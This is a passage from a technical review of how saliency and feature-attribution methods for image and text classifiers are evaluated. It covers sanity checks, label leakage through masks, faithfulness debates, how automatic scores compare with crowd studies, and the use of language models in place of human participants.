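Lu and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's first place agrees with the work on sanity checks, but they don't discuss Guided Backpropagation's second place, which is harder to reconcile with that work. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, says that methods that fail these checks can't effectively help people understand a model, even if they do well on other measures.

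Other researchers dispute that conclusion. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, covered parts of photographs with patches from a blurred copy and measured how the network's output changed. By this test of faithfulness, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients. They give two reasons why a good method might fail the randomisation test:

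- The measure of similarity favours noisy maps. Two maps of pure noise have nothing in common, so a method that produced random maps would pass with an excellent score.
- Replacing the weights near the output leaves the earlier layers as they were. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, and a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after the change.

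The second reason applies less as the random weights reach the lowest layers, and Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps were unchanged there too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) adds that Guided Backpropagation and vanilla gradient do equally well in a modified version of the checks, on tasks designed for the purpose. The faithfulness of Guided Backpropagation therefore remains disputed. Its second place with the crowd doesn't help settle the dispute, because if its maps hardly change when the weights do, people would have guessed about as well from the maps of an untrained network.

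### Labels hidden in the selection

A saliency method can also convey the label through which parts it shows, whatever those parts contain. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with L2X, which trains one network to select parts of the input and another to predict the label from them. When L2X selected a single pixel from each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the second network predicted the right digit 96% of the time.

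One pixel of a handwritten digit gives almost no information about which digit it is, but the pixel's position can serve as a code. The selecting network could identify the digit and then choose, for instance, one position for every 3 and another for every 7. Because the two networks trained together, the second could learn which digit each position stood for. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions, and the code needs only ten.

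To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on pictures with randomly chosen pixels visible, so it could not learn what a particular selection meant. EVAL-X identified only 11.4% of the digits from the pixels L2X selected. Their method, REAL-X, also trains its predicting network on random selections, and EVAL-X identified 86.7% of the digits from the pixels it selected.

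Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. An advantage of testing with people instead of a program trained on the selections is that people can't use a code they don't know, and they would need feedback to learn it. The 2021 image test gives some feedback, since a new picture normally appears only after the right answer, but each worker judged just 20 combinations of picture and ranking and so had little opportunity to learn a code. People don't need to learn a code made of meaningful words, as their high scores on film reviews with Treviso and Martins' joint training suggest.

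A selection can also leave out something important without making the label harder to guess. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. The model relies on images of the heart if a blood test for heart damage is abnormal, and on a chest X-ray if it is normal. L2X and similar methods tend to select the relevant image and omit the blood test, because the choice of image already reveals the test's result. Someone guessing the outcome from the image may do well but would not learn that the blood test mattered.

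The shape of the visible area can also give away the label. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the label is "left" or "right", depending on where an object is. A reasonable method selects pixels on the object's side, so anyone can tell the label from the position of the visible patch without looking at what is in it.

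They separate the two sources of information with an equation. Let $C$ be the label, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after masking. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

Each $I$ is a mutual information, the quantity that L2X tries to maximise. The left side is the information the masked picture gives about the label. On the right, the first term is what the visible pixels add once the mask is known, the second is what the mask gives on its own, and the third is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the masked picture. If the hidden part has a colour that occurs nowhere in the photograph, a viewer can see exactly where the mask is, so the third term is zero and all of the mask's information is counted. In the left-or-right task with equally common labels, the mask gives the full one bit of information about the label, so the pixels add none.

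Rong and colleagues found substantial leakage of this kind for popular saliency methods on real photographs. Their remedy, ROAD, fills the removed pixels with a noisy estimate based on their neighbours, which makes the mask hard to see. The leakage remains a concern, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD to correct for it.

This also weakens one of Carter and colleagues' arguments. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and these networks were right 92% to 95% of the time on new photographs reduced in the same way. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real patterns that distinguish the classes. But they had selected the pixels using the first network's predicted label, so the new networks may have learned partly from the positions of the pixels.

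Rong and colleagues tested only classifiers. To measure the effect on people, an experimenter could paint all the visible pixels the same grey and show these silhouettes to a separate group. If that group names the cat nearly as often as people who see the actual pixels, the outline alone is enough to produce most of the correct answers. This would be worth trying with Guided Backpropagation, whose top-ranked pixels tend to follow edges.

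### Jacovi and Goldberg's objection

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should keep people's judgement out of any test of faithfulness. People can judge how plausible an explanation is, but they can't tell whether it matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation.

A label-guessing test doesn't ask people for their opinion of an explanation, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly, but two of Jacovi and Goldberg's other guidelines do. The first is to avoid true labels, because an explanation of a wrong answer should be as faithful as an explanation of a right one, and true labels reflect what people think the model should do. The second is to avoid using people's success at a task as evidence of faithfulness.

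They support the second guideline with an invented system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible, so they make better decisions. The system is useful, but the highlighting misrepresents which words mattered to the model. In a label-guessing test, a similar program could beat every real saliency method without consulting the classifier. It would work out the true label by itself and show people the words they most associate with that label.

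Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing convincing explanations with faithful ones can do harm. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that the model never used.

One can reply that usefulness to people is a goal of its own, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that measuring it is important for some purposes. Lu and colleagues proposed their image test on the grounds that only people can ultimately judge how interpretable an explanation is to people. This is hard to dispute as a claim about usefulness. Someone who wants to show readers the ten most informative words of a long review can choose a method by its score, whether or not a classifier used those words.

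The objection does apply when researchers use people's guesses to draw conclusions about the classifier. In the text study, for example, Lu and colleagues infer from people's low accuracy on misclassified texts that BERT had not highlighted the right words. That inference needs separate evidence that the saliency methods were faithful.

Scoring people's guesses against the predicted label partly answers the objection. Jacovi and Goldberg list several working definitions of faithfulness, without endorsing them. Under one, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, and they mention forward simulation by people as a way to check this. But the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that people may not reach the classifier's answer even when they see pixels that are enough for the classifier. Joint training also shows that people may guess the classifier's answer from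 words that were chosen only to convey it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and must sometimes deviate from it. They recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful in general.

### Controls for an experiment with people

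The randomisation test is easy to add to a label-guessing test. The experimenter replaces the network's weights with random numbers, computes new maps for the same pictures and categories, and shows them to people who haven't seen the pictures. Suppose Guided Backpropagation has an AUC of 0.70 with the trained network and 0.68 with the randomised one, while random pixels score 0.35 (invented numbers). Nearly all of its lead over random pixels would then come from the photographs and the way the method processes them, and very little from what the network learned.

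This control also gives each method its own baseline, which Morrison and colleagues found missing from the 2021 study. Separate baselines are needed because Grad-CAM produces smooth patches whether or not the network has been trained. At the 2021 study's rates, repeating all four methods on the 950 animal pictures would cost $950 before platform fees.

A small difference between the trained and randomised networks doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. ResNets, the family used in the 2021 study, have connections that carry signals past some layers, and Binder and colleagues found that their outputs can stay similar after one layer is randomised. It is safer to randomise the whole network and to add a network trained on shuffled labels as a second comparison.

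Predicted-label scoring requires some changes to the procedure:

- The experimenter includes enough misclassified inputs to analyse them separately, since the two scoring rules agree on all the others.
- Every map explains the predicted label, and the report states this.
- The predicted label is always on the list of answers. With randomly drawn wrong labels, as in the 2021 study, "fox" might not be available to someone who sees a fox.
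- People get one guess per input. With gradual uncovering, a person who answers "fox" sees more pixels and has to try again, so the final answer no longer reflects what the first pixels conveyed.

Neither control shows directly that the classifier used the top-ranked parts. To test that, the experimenter has to change the input and observe the classifier, for example by removing the top-ranked parts and checking whether the output changes. Rong and colleagues warn, however, that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on how pixels are removed.

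The experimenter could also train a classifier to rely on a known feature, by adding a small grey square to a corner of every cat photograph in the training data and to no others. If adding the square to a picture of a dog then changes the prediction to "cat", the classifier relies on the square, and a faithful map of that prediction must rank the square near the top. People who see only a grey square will press "I don't know", so a faithful method should score poorly on these pictures at low exposure rates.

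## Comparing people's guesses with automatic scores

Researchers can also run the label-guessing test on a classifier. A program hides part of each photograph, records the classifier's label and counts the correct answers. This costs very little, and if it ranked saliency methods as people do, researchers would not need to pay people to guess. Lu and colleagues therefore ran four automatic tests alongside their 2021 image study. In 2024 they compared their text results with automatic scores that other researchers had published.

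### Four automatic tests for images

The tests differ in which pixels the experimenter removes and in whether a new classifier has to learn from the reduced photographs.

| Test | Pixels removed first | Removed from | New classifier? | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAE (keep and evaluate) | Lowest-ranked | Test photographs | No | High AUC |
| ROAE (remove and evaluate) | Highest-ranked | Test photographs | No | Low AUC |
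| KAR (keep and retrain) | Lowest-ranked | Training photographs | Yes | High AUC |
| ROAR (remove and retrain) | Highest-ranked | Training photographs | Yes | Low AUC |

In KAE, the classifier gets the top 5% of the cat photograph, then the top 10%, and so on, as a worker would. The workers' task is nearly the same, and the main differences are that they pick from a short list, can press "I don't know" and get another try after a mistake.

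ROAE hides the top-ranked pixels and shows the rest. If the classifier needs those pixels, its accuracy should collapse early.

In both tests, a classifier that learned from complete photographs may fail on one full of holes because of the holes themselves, whichever pixels are missing. KAR and ROAR try to avoid this by removing pixels from the training photographs and training a new classifier on what is left. In the version Lu and colleagues describe, the new classifier then labels complete test photographs. If it does well after learning from only the top-ranked 10% of the pixels, those pixels contain much of what distinguishes the classes. But the score then describes the new classifier, while the saliency maps were meant to explain the old one. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since each test would need 35 classifiers per dataset to cover five rankings at seven exposure rates.

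### Rank correlations with the crowd

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, and there are $n$ methods, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With the random baseline included, $n$ is 5 and the denominator, $n(n^2 - 1)$, is 120. On food, KAE's ranking differs from the crowd's only in swapping SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is $1 - (6 \times 2)/120 = 0.9$. ROAE ranks Grad-CAM last instead of first, which moves each of the others up one place. The squared differences are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the correlation is zero.

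The ranks below come from the AUCs that Lu and colleagues report.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Vanilla gradient | Random | Correlation with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food: crowd** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| KAE | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.9 |
| ROAR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.9 |
| KAR | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.7 |
| ROAE | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.0 |
| **Animals: crowd** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | – |
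| KAE | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 |
| ROAR | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| KAR | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 |
| ROAE | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.3 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that KAE matches people's guesses most closely. They also say that KAR did better than ROAR, which contradicts the paper that introduced ROAR. The AUC ranks don't support this second claim, because ROAR's correlations average 0.85 and KAR's average 0.80. The claim seems to rest on separate correlations at each exposure rate, which stayed higher for KAR when much of the picture was visible.

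### Why five ranks are weak evidence

Much of a 0.9 correlation comes from including the random baseline. Almost any sensible test will put random pixels last, as seven of the eight automatic rankings here did. If both rankings put random last and one of them orders the other four methods by chance, the correlation averages 0.5 and reaches 0.9 or more one time in six. Without the random baseline, KAE's correlation with the crowd is 0.8 on both datasets.

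The crowd's ranking is also uncertain, because vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad were nearly tied on animals. If the crowd had ranked those two the other way round, KAE's correlation on animals would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.7 and ROAR's would have risen from 0.8 to 0.9. ROAR would then have looked like the better substitute for people.

Comparing the rankings picture by picture would use far more of the data. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, treat each image as a judge that ranks the saliency methods, and check whether the judges agree. Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

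$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value near 1 means that the methods come in the same order on almost every image, so the order will probably hold for new images too. A value near 0 means that the orders look random.

Fresz and colleagues adapted this check from earlier work on automatic scores, but it would also work for the crowd's guesses. Each of the 950 animal photographs has ten trials per ranking, enough to put the rankings in a rough order for that photograph. An experimenter could then compare the crowd's order with KAE's on each photograph, instead of comparing the two overall orders once.

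### How scattered pixels affect a classifier

The AUCs show a disagreement between KAE and the crowd that the ranks don't. On animals, people did nearly as well with Guided Backpropagation (0.696) as with Grad-CAM (0.752), while the classifier did half as well with Guided Backpropagation (0.311) as with Grad-CAM (0.619). The classifier seems to have had much more trouble than people with scattered pixels.

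The random baseline supports the same conclusion. On food, people scored an AUC of 0.334 with random pixels, and the classifier scored 0.136. If accuracy never falls as more pixels appear, an AUC of 0.136 means the classifier was at most 27% accurate with half of the pixels visible. KAE may therefore rank Grad-CAM first mainly because Grad-CAM's patches leave parts of the photograph intact.

In ROAE, scattered pixels have the opposite effect, because removing them damages the whole photograph, while removing one patch leaves the rest readable. On food, the classifier's accuracy fell more slowly when Grad-CAM's top pixels were missing (AUC of 0.159) than when random ones were (0.140). It is more likely that random holes harm a classifier more than a missing patch does than that Grad-CAM is worse than chance at finding important pixels. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that removing many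 pixels amounts to adding noise, which can fool a classifier.

### Automatic tests for text

Two common scores for text measure the classifier's confidence instead of its accuracy. Let $p(x)$ be its confidence in a label given the whole text $x$, and let $x_{\text{top}}$ be the top-ranked words and $x_{\text{rest}}$ the remaining ones. Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{top}}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

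Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a review is negative. If it is still 84% confident when given only the top-ranked words, sufficiency is 0.11. If it is 67% confident without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.28. A good ranking has low sufficiency, because the top words alone preserve most of the classifier's confidence, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers that confidence sharply. Sufficiency resembles KAE, and comprehensiveness resembles ROAE.

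RACU (relative area between curves) is the text counterpart of ROAR. The experimenter removes the top-ranked words, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy falls. Two other scores use a "student" model that learns from a "teacher" model's explanations. Effectiveness measures how much the explanations help the student train, and simulability measures how often the student's predictions match the teacher's.

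Lu and colleagues compared these scores with their own results for film reviews. The last row gives each column's Spearman correlation with the crowd's results, calculated over the methods that column covers.

| | Crowd | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness | RACU | Effectiveness | Simulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 35.1 | 93.1 | 82.99 |
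| Vanilla gradient | 79.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 25.4 | 92.0 | 83.14 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 | – | 94.55 | 86.27 |
| Attention, last layer | 66.9 | – | – | – | – | 85.18 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 0.39 | 0.06 | – | 92.7 | – |
| Input×Grad | 52.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 16.9 | 91.95 | 83.27 |
| Random baseline | 42.9 | 0.29 | 0.04 | – | 91.5 | – |
| LIME | 39.0 | 0.06 | 0.32 | – | 91.95 | – |
| **Correlation with crowd** | – | 0.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.60 |

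LIME ranks first on sufficiency and comprehensiveness but last in the crowd study. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that a method can do well on automatic scores without doing well with people. That may be true, but the two results probably come from different LIME explanations. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness figures are from another group's experiments, which also used BERT-Base and IMDB, and LIME may have had only 25 samples per text in the crowd study.

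Excluding LIME raises the correlation with the crowd from 0.13 to 0.81 for comprehensiveness and from 0.00 to 0.60 for sufficiency. The apparent conflict between these scores and people's guesses therefore depends mostly on whether LIME ran properly in 2024.

Even with enough samples, LIME might do better on these scores than it does with people. It scores words by deleting them and recording the classifier's output, which is very close to what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could calculate both automatic scores for the same word lists the crowd saw, without recruiting new workers.

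The agreements in the table are no better supported than the conflicts. RACU ranks the methods in the same order as the crowd, but it covers only three methods, so a random order would match one time in six. Its scores also come from a different model, RoBERTa. Lu and colleagues report complete agreement with two more scores, but each covers only two methods, and they acknowledge that this may explain the agreement. Simulability has a negative correlation, but its five values lie within 3.3 points of each other and come from yet another model.

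Automatic scores and people's guesses can be expected to disagree somewhat even when everything runs correctly. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) distinguishes automatic tests, which examine how faithfully an explanation reflects the model, from human tests, which examine how people perceive the model through the explanation. In 2021, Lu and colleagues treated the crowd's ranking as the truth and graded the automatic tests against it. This makes sense if the aim is to predict how well people will guess, but a low correlation with the crowd isn't a fault in a test meant to find out what the classifier used.

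### Language models in the place of people

A language model that accepts images can replicate the crowd's task more closely than ResNet50 can, because it can take the same instructions and mask as input and choose from the same list. Researchers have begun to test such models as substitutes for participants in studies of explanations, though mostly on other tasks.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated one user study with seven language models in place of people. The original participants had rated explanations of a program's decisions, such as whether a person was over the alcohol limit for driving, and then predicted its decisions on new cases. The researchers distinguish between reaching the same conclusions as the original study about which explanations are better and giving similar answers case by case. The models reproduced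 most of the study's conclusions, but the results varied with the model and whether it could see its earlier answers.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) adapted five published studies for 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. The studies used explanations for different purposes, such as teaching people a rule or persuading them to watch a film. The rank correlation between models and people averaged 0.65 across all studies and models. The best model, GPT-5 mini, averaged 0.88, and the worst, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 0.31.

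These averages have the same weakness as the correlations for images. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Without ties, a correlation in those studies could only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and half of the possible orders give a positive value. The film study is more informative because it compared six conditions, and its correlations averaged 0.76.

Kenny and colleagues also give a condition under which a model must rank two explanations as people do. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average result with explanation $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the model's average minus people's. The order is certain to be the same if

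$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

A model can score 20 points above people and still rank the methods correctly, as long as its scores are about 20 points too high for every method. It is also more likely to order two methods correctly when the difference between them is large. In a label-guessing test, a model might well rank Grad-CAM above random pixels, as people's scores do, but get the order of SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient wrong.

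Running the model more often doesn't remove this error. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 runs or test cases were enough to recover about 93% of the comparisons between conditions, but they checked this against the model's own ranking from the full data, not against people's ranking. Repeated answers from one model also vary, but not necessarily in the way that people's answers do, for example because people know different dishes.

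### When the model already knows the answer

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that a language model can do well in an explanation study without using the explanations. They asked models to predict a classifier's labels for new texts. In some conditions they first showed the models explanations of the classifier's other predictions, and in one they provided only the task and the class names.

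The researchers chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A model that always gave the true label would therefore match the classifier 50% of the time. With no explanations or examples, models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed the scores little. On IMDB, the models gave the true label almost every time, whatever else they were given.

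These models read each new text in full. A label-guessing test hides most of the text, so a model can't ignore the ranking as easily. But IMDB reviews are widely available, and a model that has memorised one might recognise it from a few unusual words, a problem that new texts would avoid. Poché and colleagues tested models with at most 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may behave differently.

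They also tried replacing class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that models would have to rely on the explanations. An explanation that only named the class then scored best, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. The same could happen with ranked words if a method ranked "sports" first for every sports item.

### A substitute that recognises too much

Models vary widely in how well they recognise fragmented objects. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) broke the outlines of everyday objects into short lines or dots and asked 50 people to choose among 12 categories. People were still right half of the time when shown 35% of the fragments. Most of the more than 1,000 vision models tested did barely better than chance (8%), but GPT-4o did nearly as well as people.

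People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time. The fragments also followed the objects' outlines instead of a saliency map. Still, the experiment shows that a poor result with ResNet50 may not hold for newer models, and that a model used in place of people may be much weaker than they are or about as good.

A model that is better than people causes a different problem. In this invented example, people and a model see the top 5% of the same 100 photographs:

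| Ranking | People | Model | Model minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 97% | 27 points |
| B | 40% | 98% | 58 points |
| Random | 15% | 90% | 75 points |

People do far better with A than with B, but the model recognises nearly all the photographs and gets one more right with B. The model's scores differ from people's by 31 points more for one method than for the other. This exceeds the 30-point gap between people's own results for A and B, so Kenny and colleagues' condition fails. A researcher who used the model would conclude that A and B are equally helpful and barely better than random pixels.

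Kenny and colleagues met this ceiling in one of their text studies, where participants classified short biographies. The models were so accurate without help that the explanations had little room to improve their answers, and the researchers left the study out of their main results. They advise particular caution with text classification, which is also the task in Lu and colleagues' text study.

Showing the model fewer pixels would lower its scores but would also test a different part of the ranking. A method may choose the first 1% of pixels well and the next 4% badly, and people's guesses at 5% depend on both.

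The model may also use patterns that people can't see, as Carter and colleagues' networks did with tiny photographs. If a language model could do this too, it would give a high score to a ranking that is almost useless to people.

Training a model on the explanations to stand in for people increases this risk. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains an "agent" model on top-ranked words to predict another model's answers, then subtracts the accuracy of an agent trained without them to remove what the agent could have predicted anyway. But an agent can learn during training that an otherwise meaningless word signals a label, as happened with Treviso and Martins' jointly trained programs. A new participant would have no way to know this.

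### Checking agreement item by item

A model and people can be equally accurate but recognise different inputs. If each recognises 70 of 100 photographs, they may agree on all 100 or on as few as 40. Two unrelated sets of answers with that success rate would agree on 58 by chance, so agreement on 60 would be poor.

The evidence on this kind of agreement is mixed. In Qu and colleagues' study, BART's estimates of the sentiment of single words agreed closely with people's judgements. That is encouraging for reviews, where people often guess from one emotional word, but the study didn't test BART on misleading combinations such as "great film". *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni could predict how 673 people would describe their experience of short videos. The models' predictions agreed with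 individuals' answers much less than people's answers agreed with each other. However, those answers were a matter of taste, whereas a label-guessing test has a correct answer.

None of these studies gave people and a language model the same top-ranked pixels or words and compared their guesses. The closest is *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), in which 60 workers and several models described 200 photographs with about a third of each photograph covered. Comparing these with descriptions of the full photographs shows which regions people and models depend on.

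An experimenter who wants to use a model in place of people should first test it on a sample that people have also judged. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. A simple check for a label-guessing test would use five people's answers to 100 masked photographs. The experimenter leaves out one person, measures how often that person's answers match those of the other four, and then does the same with the model's answers in that person's place. Repeating this for each of the five people shows whether the model agrees with the group as often as a person does.

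The answers should include wrong labels and "I don't know", because a model that always guesses can agree with people when they are right but still give a label when they are unsure. The experimenter should also run the check separately for each saliency method. A model might answer like a person when it sees Grad-CAM's patches but recognise far more than a person from scattered pixels, and an average over all methods would hide the difference.
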